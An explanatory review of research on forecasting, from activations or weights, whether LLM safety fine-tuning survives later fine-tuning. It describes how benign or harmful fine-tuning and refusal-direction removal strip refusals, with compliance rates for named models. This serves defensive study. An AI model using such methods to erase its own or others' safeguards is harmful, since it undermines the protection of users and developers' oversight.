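# Predicting from internal representations whether safety fine-tuning will hold

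## How safety training comes undone, and what a forecast would have to say

A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which a developer trains it to continue a very large body of text. Safety fine-tuning comes next, and it trains the model to refuse harmful requests or removes a harmful skill or trait. Companies and individual users often train released models again on their own data, for example to answer medical questions or write code. Later fine-tuning is any training that follows safety fine-tuning, and it is benign when its data contain nothing harmful. Even benign later fine-tuning can cause reversion, the return of behaviour that safety fine-tuning had removed.

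Developers usually test refusals before they release a model, but these tests give little warning of how later training will affect them. Developers would benefit from a measurement of the network's internals that predicts which models will keep their safety fine-tuning. Several research groups have proposed such measurements since 2025. Judging these proposals requires defining some terms and checking exactly what each one forecasts.

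### Reversion after harmless training

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, refuses when a user asks how to rob a bank. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained it separately on two datasets, neither of which suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. After 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, the model answered the same request with a numbered plan that started with research into the bank's security. After equally long training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refused.

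The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing (many papers call it the attack success rate). For this Llama model, the rate was 0.7% before the later fine-tuning. Alpaca and two similar instruction collections raised it to between 34% and 59%, while GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions left it below 2%. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also started at 0.7%, so the two would have looked equally safe in a refusal test before the later fine-tuning. But the same three instruction collections raised Qwen's rate only to between 11% and 22%.

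Cao and colleagues made 138 retrained models from eight originals, and in 84 of them harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points. The type of training data explains much of the pattern, but there are exceptions. Retraining on GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points but had no such effect on the other seven originals. Runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A score computed on the starting model cannot account for this variation between seeds, which limits how accurate such a forecast can be.

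How a model is later fine-tuned also matters. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) did their own safety fine-tuning of LLaMA2-7B and then trained it on GSM8K, after which it answered 66.0% of harmful requests. They made three passes over 5,000 problems, far more training than Cao and colleagues used, but the models and the safety fine-tuning also differed, and nobody has isolated which difference caused the damage. Anyone who calls a model fragile therefore needs to specify the later training they mean.

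Fine-tuning has been known to weaken safety training since 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset with no harmful content, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in the same model and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. These rates count only answers that a GPT-4 judge gave its highest harmfulness score, which is one reason not to compare them with rates from other studies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) described safety training as acting mainly on the first few words of an answer.

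*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples could raise the rate at which models comply with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while the internal signals that mark a request as harmful survived. Cao and colleagues found much the same, as did *DataShield* (2026), a study of how to filter training data. If models can still recognize harm after they stop refusing, measuring recognition alone may not reveal that safety training has failed.

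Further training can undo more than refusal. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and relearning is the return of that knowledge after a little further training. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful dataset, such as insecure computer code. In the bank-robbery case, by contrast, the training data contained nothing harmful.

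### What there is to measure inside a network

A model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, and passes the total to the next layer. Most measurements in this field start from the residual stream. A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, such as how harmful a request is.

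Suppose a network computed just two numbers for each request, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 1), so a request's score is three times its first number plus its second. The harmful average scores 15 and the harmless average 5, so a sensible threshold is 10, halfway between. A new request at (3, 2) scores 11 and counts as harmful. This rule is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. In practice, researchers usually fit a probe's weights to labelled examples instead of subtracting averages, but the result is still a weighted sum and a threshold.

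Suppose later fine-tuning moves the same request to (2, 2). Its score drops to 8, which is below the old threshold but still above the harmless average. Cao and colleagues looked for such shifts by fitting probes on each original model and applying them unchanged to the retrained versions. Fitting a new probe on each retrained model would show only that the information is still there in some form.

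The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests is called the refusal direction, because removing it from the activations can stop a model from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven groups of refusals and found that these directions differed. Those for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many parts, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers try to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. The paper found a core of features common to all refusals and others specific to one kind.

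Most experiments on reversion use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give the standard formula:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

W is an original weight matrix, B and A are the two small matrices, r (the rank) sets their size, and α scales their effect. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance on the instruction collections to between 53% and 84%, compared with 34% to 59% for LoRA. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA makes the early collapse less severe, but protects less as the training data grow. A forecast that has worked only with LoRA may therefore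 not be reliable for anyone who trains the whole model.

### Grading a score

Two figures describe the errors of a yes-or-no test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Cao and colleagues applied a frozen probe to retrained models that had lost refusals, reading it just before the answer begins. The probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones, so its median sensitivity was 61% and its specificity was 100%.

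Both figures depend on the threshold, but a third, the AUROC, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe that missed 39% of harmful requests still had an AUROC of at least 0.981 because, as in the toy example, the scores had fallen below the old threshold but mostly kept their order.

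In a forecast of which models will revert, each case is a model instead of a request, and accuracy needs to be compared with the base rate. A prediction that all 138 of Cao and colleagues' retrained models would revert, by their ten-point standard, would have been right 61% of the time, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

For graded outcomes, researchers mostly report the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Across the 138 models, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.87 between how far apart the frozen probe still placed harmful and harmless requests, just before the answer, and how much harmful compliance had risen. This is a strong correlation, but both measurements came after retraining, so it describes damage rather than forecasting it. In small samples,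 a perfect correlation can also arise by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a score unrelated to the outcome has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly.

The strictest check is external validation, in which researchers fix a predictor and test it on cases that they did not use to build it, ideally cases that other people collected. Scores tend to drop in these tests. In the original models, Cao and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests came from the same collections as the probes' training examples. On requests from other collections, the AUROC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96, and it was lower still when the harmless requests sounded dangerous.

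### Four different forecasts

"Predicting reversion" can mean at least four things, and success at one of them says little about the others.

| Question | What researchers measure | When | Outcome to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model will revert? | One score per model | Before later fine-tuning | Harmful-compliance rate of each model after the same later fine-tuning |
| Which training data will cause it? | One score per training example or dataset | Before later fine-tuning | Harmful-compliance rate after training on high-scoring and on low-scoring data |
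| On which prompts will it show? | One score per test request | Before later fine-tuning | Whether the retrained model answers that request |
| At what point in training? | One signal, at repeated intervals | During later fine-tuning | Whether the signal moves before harmful compliance rises |

*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's activations can predict how well its safety training will hold. It computed a fragility score from each model's activations before retraining, then measured harmful compliance after LoRA training on up to 200 harmless examples. The study retrained seven models, and each supplies one data point, however many requests go into its score.

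Wang and colleagues scored training examples instead of models. For each example, they calculated how one training step on it would change the weights, and whether that change pointed more toward a deliberately harmful version of the model or toward a safety-trained one. There are thousands of training examples, so it is far easier to gather statistics on them than on models. But a good ranking of examples doesn't show which of two models the worst examples would damage more.

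How well probe scores identify the harmful requests a retrained model will answer depends heavily on whether they are measured before or after retraining. Cao and colleagues used probe scores to separate the requests that a retrained model answered from those it still refused. Scores from the retrained model did this fairly well, with a median AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96 depending on the model. Scores for the same requests from the original model, the only ones a forecast could use, reached just 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

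A warning signal during training is useful if it leaves time to stop. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, the weights moved quickly in the harmful direction while a safety score slipped only from about 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. An alarm based on the weights could therefore have gone off before most of the drop in safety. There seems to be less time to act in Cao and colleagues' runs. After 25 of 200 steps, the probe's separation had already halved in the models that would lose refusals, but harmful compliance had by then risen 9 points of an eventual 22, and an ordinary refusal test could have caught it.

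### Fragile models and lasting methods

Medicine distinguishes between two kinds of forecast that research on models mostly does not separate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* defines a prognostic biomarker as one that identifies how likely an event, such as a relapse, is in people who have the disease. A predictive biomarker identifies people who are more likely than otherwise similar people to benefit from, or be harmed by, a particular treatment. The two are often confused because the everyday sense of "predictive" covers both.

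For language models the safety method plays the part of the treatment, and reversion that of the relapse. A prognostic score marks a model as fragile whatever safety method it received. A predictive score indicates which safety method will last in it. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers*, write the outcome as a sum:

f(X, T) = h(X) + z(X) · T

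Here X is the measurement and T is the treatment, coded 0 for one option and 1 for the other. The term h(X) is the prognostic part, which is present under either option. The term z(X) is the effect of switching from option 0 to option 1, and X is predictive to the extent that this effect varies with X. Most real markers are partly prognostic and partly predictive.

A prognostic score is easy to confuse with a predictive one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under safety method A, models with a high score revert to 60% harmful compliance and models with a low score to 20%. If the figures under method B are 50% and 10%, the score is purely prognostic, because B is ten points better for both groups and the score doesn't help in choosing a method. If they are 15% and 40%, the score is predictive, because high-scoring models should get B and low-scoring ones A. A researcher who tested only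 method A would see 60% and 20% in both cases. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* explains that one usually cannot tell the two kinds of biomarker apart by studying only patients who received one therapy.

A purely prognostic score can still be worth having. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argues that when a treatment brings everyone the same relative benefit, patients with a poor prognosis gain most in absolute terms. The same arithmetic holds for models. A safeguard that halves reversion everywhere saves 30 points in a model headed for 60% and 5 points in one headed for 10%, so a developer with a limited budget would spend it on the first. (In the additive formula above, that already counts as a predictive effect. Whether a marker is "predictive" depends partly on whether one counts in points or in proportions.)

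Existing studies tend to compare either models or safety methods. Lee and colleagues compared models that each came with their developer's own safety training, so their data cannot separate a fragile model from a fragile method. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied many safety methods to mainly one image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5. They found that with several methods that had looked safe, explicit or violent pictures returned after benign fine-tuning. These results rank the methods but cannot show whether the ranking would change with some internal property of the model.

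To help a developer choose a safety method, the measurement must also be taken before any method is applied, but Lee and colleagues' score needs a model that has already had its safety training. In medicine, a patient receives one treatment and nobody observes what the other would have done, so z(X) has to come from comparing different people. Researchers here have an advantage because they can copy a model, apply a different safety method to each copy, and then give every copy the same later fine-tuning.

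## A fragility score computed before any further training

*Skin-Deep* proposes the Geometric Fragility Score, which compares the activations of a released chat model with those of its base model, which has only been pretrained. A higher score should mean a more fragile model. Lee and colleagues ranked sixteen open models by this score and retrained seven of them.

### From activations to a single number

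The calculation begins with a set of harmful prompts and a matched set of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues ran both sets through the released model and its base model, and recorded the residual stream in every layer at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer would begin. When they read the first token instead, the separation that the score depends on almost disappeared in the five models they checked.

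In each layer they then looked for a direction that had become important since pretraining. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most. Used alone, it might pick up something like the topic of a prompt, which the base model represents just as strongly. Contrastive PCA uses a second cloud to cancel such shared variation. In its standard form, it takes the leading direction of

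C(released) − α · C(base)

Each C is a covariance matrix, which records how far a model's activations spread in every direction, and α sets how heavily the base model's spread counts against a direction. Suppose the released model has a variance of 10 along one direction, where the base model has 9, and 6 along another, where the base model has 1. Ordinary PCA would choose the first direction. Contrastive PCA with α = 1 would choose the second, because 6 − 1 is more than 10 − 9. The chosen direction reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, including ordinary training to follow instructions, so it may capture more than safety.

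Lee and colleagues therefore measured how well each direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. At d = 3, a threshold halfway between the averages misplaces about 7% of prompts if both groups have bell-shaped distributions. They found the direction on half of the prompts and measured d on the other half, getting 3.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, 2.97 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 2.88 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.71 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. All four models therefore separate the two kinds of prompts about equally well.

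The last ingredient is the angle between the contrastive direction and the refusal direction. The score uses the cosine of that angle without its sign, written c, which is 1 when the two directions lie on the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula is

score = Σ (ℓ/L) · |d| · (1 − c)

where ℓ is the number of the layer, L is the number of layers in the model, and the sum runs over all layers. Take layer 24 of 32, with invented values of d = 3 and c = 0.2. It contributes 0.75 × 3 × 0.8 = 1.8. If the contrastive direction lay closer to the refusal direction, with c = 0.6, the contribution would fall to 0.9. The same separation in layer 8 would contribute only 0.6, because late layers weigh more. (The published scores run from 0.16 to 2.33. That is small for a sum over some thirty layers like these, so they look more like averages.)

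The formula gives a higher fragility score to a model that separates harmful from harmless prompts more sharply, unless the separation lies along the refusal direction. This is because activations can distinguish harmful prompts without that information causing the model to refuse. Lee and colleagues suggest that refusal is harder for a small update to erase when the separation lies close to the refusal direction, but they call this an interpretation, not a proof.

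Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusals after benign fine-tuning to the last layers of the network. The signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the retrained one restored 96.9% of the margin by which the safety-trained model had favoured refusing. If later fine-tuning mostly disturbs the last steps between recognizing harm and refusing, a useful score has to measure something about that link, which the angle term is meant to do.

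Lee and colleagues' own experiments give the attempt mixed support. In six models, they removed one direction at a time from the activations and counted refusals. Removing the contrastive direction, which the score uses, clearly reduced refusals in only one model, Mistral-7B-v0.2, from 31% to 9%. Removing the refusal direction clearly reduced them in three. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the refusal direction lowered refusals only from 96% of requests to 92%. Lee and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from Gemma because its refusal rate started so close to 100%, but that high rate left plenty of room for a decrease. The small drop is therefore some evidence against the idea that Gemma is sturdy because its safety training lies near the refusal direction.

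### One partial survivor among seven

Lee and colleagues retrained the models using LoRA on between 5 and 200 harmless examples, then gave each retrained model 50 harmful requests. The table lists the seven models from highest score to lowest, with their harmful-compliance rates before retraining and at four of the training sizes.

| Model | Score | Before | 5 examples | 10 examples | 150 examples | 200 examples |
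|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

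After 200 examples, six of the seven models answered every harmful request. Gemma, which had the lowest fragility score, answered 68% on average across three random seeds, with individual runs ranging from 48% to 80%. Its separation was similar to the others', but its contrastive direction was closer to the refusal direction. Averaged over layers, c was 0.33 for Gemma and between 0.10 and 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

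Lee and colleagues describe Gemma as the model that retains the most refusal, but Gemma answered all 50 requests after training on 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, and some refusals reappeared only at 200. Had the experiment stopped at 150 examples, all seven models would have tied and there would have been no differences for the score to predict. The recovery at 200 is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because the experiment used three seeds. It is unclear why more training on harmless examples would bring refusals back, or whether the other models would also recover with longer training.

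### How much one survivor can prove

Five of the seven models (Gemma, Tulu and the three Qwen models) were safe to begin with, meaning they answered at most 10% of the harmful requests. If the score were unrelated to durability, the survivor would have a 20% chance of having the lowest score among these five, and about a 14% chance among all seven. Researchers usually want a probability of 5% or less before they take a result seriously, and a single survivor could reach that only in a group of at least twenty.

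The table can be read more favourably. Of the five models that started safe, Tulu had the highest score and was the first to break. It complied with 80% of requests after five examples, while the other four complied with at most 4%. A random ranking would put Tulu at the top and Gemma at the bottom only one time in twenty. This pattern is more interesting than the result Lee and colleagues emphasize, but it combines an outcome at 5 examples with another at 200, and nobody specified that combination beforehand. With seven training sizes to choose from, one can easily find a pattern that fits. The three Qwen models, which scored in between, also show no trend at five examples, where they differ by at most two requests out of 50.

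Lee and colleagues added Tulu, Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-14B as a held-out check on the pattern in their four core models. All three had higher scores than Gemma, and all three lost every refusal. This is consistent with the score, but a guess that every new model would revert would have been just as accurate. A harder check would use models whose scores predict that their refusals will last. Lee and colleagues did not retrain the three of the sixteen ranked models that scored below Gemma: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (1.279), Yi-1.5-9B (0.962) and Mistral-Nemo-12B (0.160). If the score works, these should hold up better than Gemma, provided they refuse harmful requests in the first place.

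Gemma also differs from the other six models in more than its score. It is the only model from its family, while three of the others are Qwen models and two, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu, are Llamas. If models from the same family tend to respond alike, the experiment compares only four families, and the probability of a match by chance rises to one in four. Gemma also has its own pretraining data, its own safety training and a somewhat different design. Lee and colleagues left it out of their test of token positions because its attention layers, which pass information between tokens, mix in nearby words in a way that would have confused the comparison. Any of these differences could explain the result at 200 examples.

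Pretrained Gemma is not especially sturdy in itself, so pretraining looks unlikely to explain any sturdiness in the released model. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave the pretrained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B the same safety fine-tuning, on about 7,700 examples. Before any later fine-tuning, the Gemma version gave harmful answers to 8% of test requests and the Llama version to 3%. After training on Alpaca, the figures were 63% and 32%. If the released Gemma really is sturdy, the cause is probably what Google did after pretraining or the particular training that Lee and colleagues applied.

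That training was unusually destructive. Every model in the table except Qwen-2.5-3B answered all 50 harmful requests after ten harmless examples, whereas Cao and colleagues' instruction collections raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance to between 34% and 59% after 1,600 examples. Other groups found almost no damage. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on common-sense reasoning tasks, and its compliance on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, rose from 0.19% to 0.58%. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary LoRA on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%. In the sample answers that Lee and colleagues print, the retrained Gemma opens with "Sure, here is", exactly as AdvBench's target answers do. This suggests that their training pushed the model toward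 compliance more strongly than most harmless data would, which may explain the difference.

Such harsh training makes a forecast hard to test, because a score can only rank models whose outcomes differ. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately harmful training also brought models to similarly high levels of harmfulness. They retrained 21 open models with many methods, trying 40 configurations of each method on each model, and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general abilities largely intact. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all averaged between 0.82 and 0.85. Harmless training left Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 0.35, even after the same search for damaging settings. Milder training of this kind leaves more room for models to differ, so it would test a fragility score more fairly.

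The score depends on the prompt format. Lee and colleagues computed the ranking on raw prompts, without the markers that surround a user's message in a chat. When they added the markers, the largest separation in any layer rose from 2.44 to 7.32 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.72 to 7.12 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. They also computed scores in chat format for eight models, but Gemma was not among them, so it is unknown whether it would still have the lowest score of the seven in the format people use. In those eight models, weighting all layers equally instead of favouring late ones produced a ranking that correlated only 0.69 with the original.

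Lee and colleagues are fairly careful in their claims. They claim a link between score and durability only for the models they retrained, and more narrowly for those that started safe, and they call for validation on larger held-out sets. They used only English prompts and tested no model above 32 billion parameters. The four highest scores all belong to models trained only with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. They treat this pattern as a hypothesis too, and retrained only one of the four models, Tulu. Their conclusion still recommends the score as a practical check before release, but one model that partly kept its safety after retraining is too little evidence for that recommendation.

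### An earlier score based on disturbed weights

Before *Skin-Deep*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to score a model ahead of fine-tuning in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random noise to a model's weights and tested when it stopped refusing harmful requests. Small disturbances had almost no effect, but safety collapsed abruptly beyond a certain size. They named the safe region around the original weights the "safety basin". Their score, VISAGE, is 100 minus the harmful-compliance rate, averaged over many random disturbances up to half the size of the weights. A model with a high VISAGE score should stay safer after fine-tuning.

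They checked this forecast on two models. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.32 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.26. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama answered 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. After a hundred examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. The models' order matches the forecast both times, but with only two models, a meaningless score would get the order right half the time by chance. The gaps between the models are also at most four points, while Cao and colleagues' runs differed by a median of five points when only the random seed changed.

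A model's VISAGE score can also change without any change to its weights. The score of one Mistral model fell from 74.11 to 20.78 when Peng and colleagues removed its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Although the evidence for VISAGE is thin, others have used it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats a higher VISAGE score as a sign that its repair method makes safety more robust.

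### Changing only the amount of safety data

A cleaner way to study durability is to vary one thing in a single model. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization to give four copies of Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety fine-tuning, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples. They then trained each copy on GSM8K school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics training, each copy gave harmful answers to at most 1 of 100 AdvBench requests, so a refusal test could not have distinguished them. After it, their rates of harmful answers differed widely.

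The paper reports inconsistent harmful-compliance rates after GSM8K. For the copy with the least safety data, the rate is 33% in the text, 53% in the appendix and 47% in another comparison. For the copy with the most, it is 15% in the text and 11% elsewhere. More safety data helped in every version, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Hsiung and colleagues found the same tendency with smaller amounts of safety data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, their Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 56% of requests if it had first been trained on 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, 41% with 5,000 and 32% with the full set. But these versions already differed before the Alpaca fine-tuning, with rates of 22%, 7% and 3%.

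Perin and colleagues explain the difference through the weights. Safety training changes each weight matrix by some amount, ΔW_align, and later fine-tuning changes it again by ΔW_ft. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits ΔW_align into simple pieces and orders them by size. The k largest pieces define what Perin and colleagues call the safety subspace. They then calculate how much of the total change lies in that subspace, before and after the later fine-tuning:

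R_align = ‖P(ΔW_align)‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

P keeps only the part of a change in the safety subspace, and the double bars stand for overall size, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose safety training moved the weights by 4 units inside the subspace and 3 units outside it. The overall size is 5, so R_align is 4/5, or 0.8. Later fine-tuning reduces the change inside to 3 units and increases the change outside to 4, so R_ft is 3/5, or 0.6. The ratio R_ft/R_align is 0.75, so the safety subspace accounts for a quarter less of the total change than before.

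The four copies gave these results with the ten largest pieces, averaged over all weight matrices. The compliance rates come from the appendix, which lists them beside the ratios.

| Safety examples | Harmful compliance after GSM8K | R_align | R_ft | R_ft/R_align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 53% | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 |
| 32,800 | 32% | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 |
| 45,000 | 36% | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 |
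| 65,600 | 15% | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 |

The copies that kept more of their safety training in the weights mostly kept more of their refusals too. But computing R_ft requires the fine-tuned model's weights, and anyone who has those can give the model a hundred harmful requests and count how many it answers. The ratio may help explain why safety was lost, but developers cannot use it to predict the loss before fine-tuning.

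R_align, by contrast, can be computed before later fine-tuning, though Perin and colleagues did not propose it as a forecast. Its ranking of these four copies almost matches the outcomes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The copies with lower values, whose safety training was spread over more pieces, tended to last better. But of the 24 possible rankings, 4 agree with the outcomes at least this well and another 4 disagree at least as strongly. Since nobody had predicted the direction, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance one time in three.

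Perin and colleagues also tested the correlation by changing the weights directly. Their method, LoX, enlarges the largest components of the weight change made by safety training, before anyone fine-tunes the model further. In the copy with 65,600 safety examples, LoX cut harmful compliance from 52% to 7% after training on Dolly, a harmless instruction collection, and from 63% to 9% after training on 100 harmful examples. This is better evidence that the safety subspace matters than any ranking of four copies. The method was less reliable in the copy with 22,500 safety examples, where it raised harmful compliance from 69% to 81% after a short training meant to make the model "absolutely obedient".

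The benefit of more safety data did not carry over fully to a second model either. Perin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B-v0.3. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the version with 65,600 safety examples did better than the one with 22,500, at 69% against 80%, but after fine-tuning on GSM8K it did worse, at 22% against 12%. A developer who chose the Mistral version with more safety data would have picked the wrong one for a mathematics application, so the reliability of even this simple predictor depends on what the later training contains.

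## Forecasting which training data will undo safety

If the damage depends so much on the later training data, a developer can keep the model fixed and try to predict which datasets, or which single examples, will do harm. These predictions are easier to test than a ranking of models, because researchers can train one copy of a model on high-scoring examples and another on low-scoring ones, so that the copies differ only in their data. The seven models in *Skin-Deep* differed in many ways at once.

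### Projecting examples onto a trait

One family of scores uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. The researcher writes two contrasting prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. Asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, a model playing an evil character might advise keeping the cash. A second model grades the answers, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended character. The vector is the difference between the average activations in one layer:

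v = average(answers with the trait) − average(answers without it)

Adding v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, so the direction influences behaviour.

A forecast also depends on the direction keeping its meaning as training changes the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer published many intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model, though they pointed only roughly the same way as the vectors from the end of pretraining (cosine of about 0.3). Fine-tuning is tiny compared with pretraining, so a vector measured just before fine-tuning should remain valid.

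To score a training example, one measures how far its answer lies along the vector and subtracts the same measurement for the answer the model would have given by itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write this "projection difference" as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer in the training data, y′ the model's own answer, and a the activations. Suppose the training answer to a medical question scores 7 for malice and the model's own answer scores 2. The difference is 5, so training on the example should push the model toward malice. If a prompt asks for a villain's speech, the training answer may also score 7, but the model's own speech might score 6.5. Training on that example would teach it little. A cheaper version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and cannot tell these two cases apart.

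Kowal and colleagues connected these scores to influence functions, an older and slower way of estimating what would change if one training example counted slightly more. The standard formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

∇L is the weight change that training on the example would produce, ∇φ is the weight change that would most affect the behaviour of interest, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The derivation replaces the behaviour with movement along v, treats H as if all weights were equally sensitive, and leaves out how a weight change made for one text carries over to another. The result is roughly the projection difference. The last two steps discard a lot of information, so the derivation gives a reason to try the score but doesn't guarantee that it works.

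The experiments used four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, bad medical advice, unpleasant opinions, and mathematics with mistakes. Half the examples in each were bad. Kowal and colleagues scored every example, removed those with the highest or the lowest scores, retrained Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, and had a language model grade how evil or sycophantic the resulting model was. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. The most accurate method on Qwen was a hybrid that uses the influence formula with a trait vector as its target. The projection scores often matched ordinary influence functions and were much faster to compute. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 and influence functions 1,161.

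These datasets make the task fairly easy, because someone who read the examples could have spotted much of the bad half. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tried persona vectors on a subtler problem. It compared two ways of writing documents that teach a model the same false fact, and measured both sets along eight undesirable traits in Qwen3.6-27B. Only sycophancy separated the two sets for all seven facts, by between 0.24 and 0.56 standard deviations. Even that difference may be an artefact, since the instructions for writing one of the sets demanded that the text assert the claim and never qualify it, which is a compliant stance in itself. The method also covers only traits that somebody has chosen in advance. (Sparse autoencoder features are an alternative to persona vectors, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) mentions work that filters fine-tuning data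 by closeness to toxic ones.)

### The Overlap Score and the curvature argument

Another approach looks at the weights and asks whether later training moves them in directions on which safety depends. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, identify those directions with the Fisher matrix, which records how sharply a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. For a small change Δθ, the damage to a behaviour is approximately

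damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher matrix computed on examples of that behaviour. Take a model with two weights, to which the behaviour has sensitivities of 100 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 costs ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, and moving the second equally far costs only 0.005.

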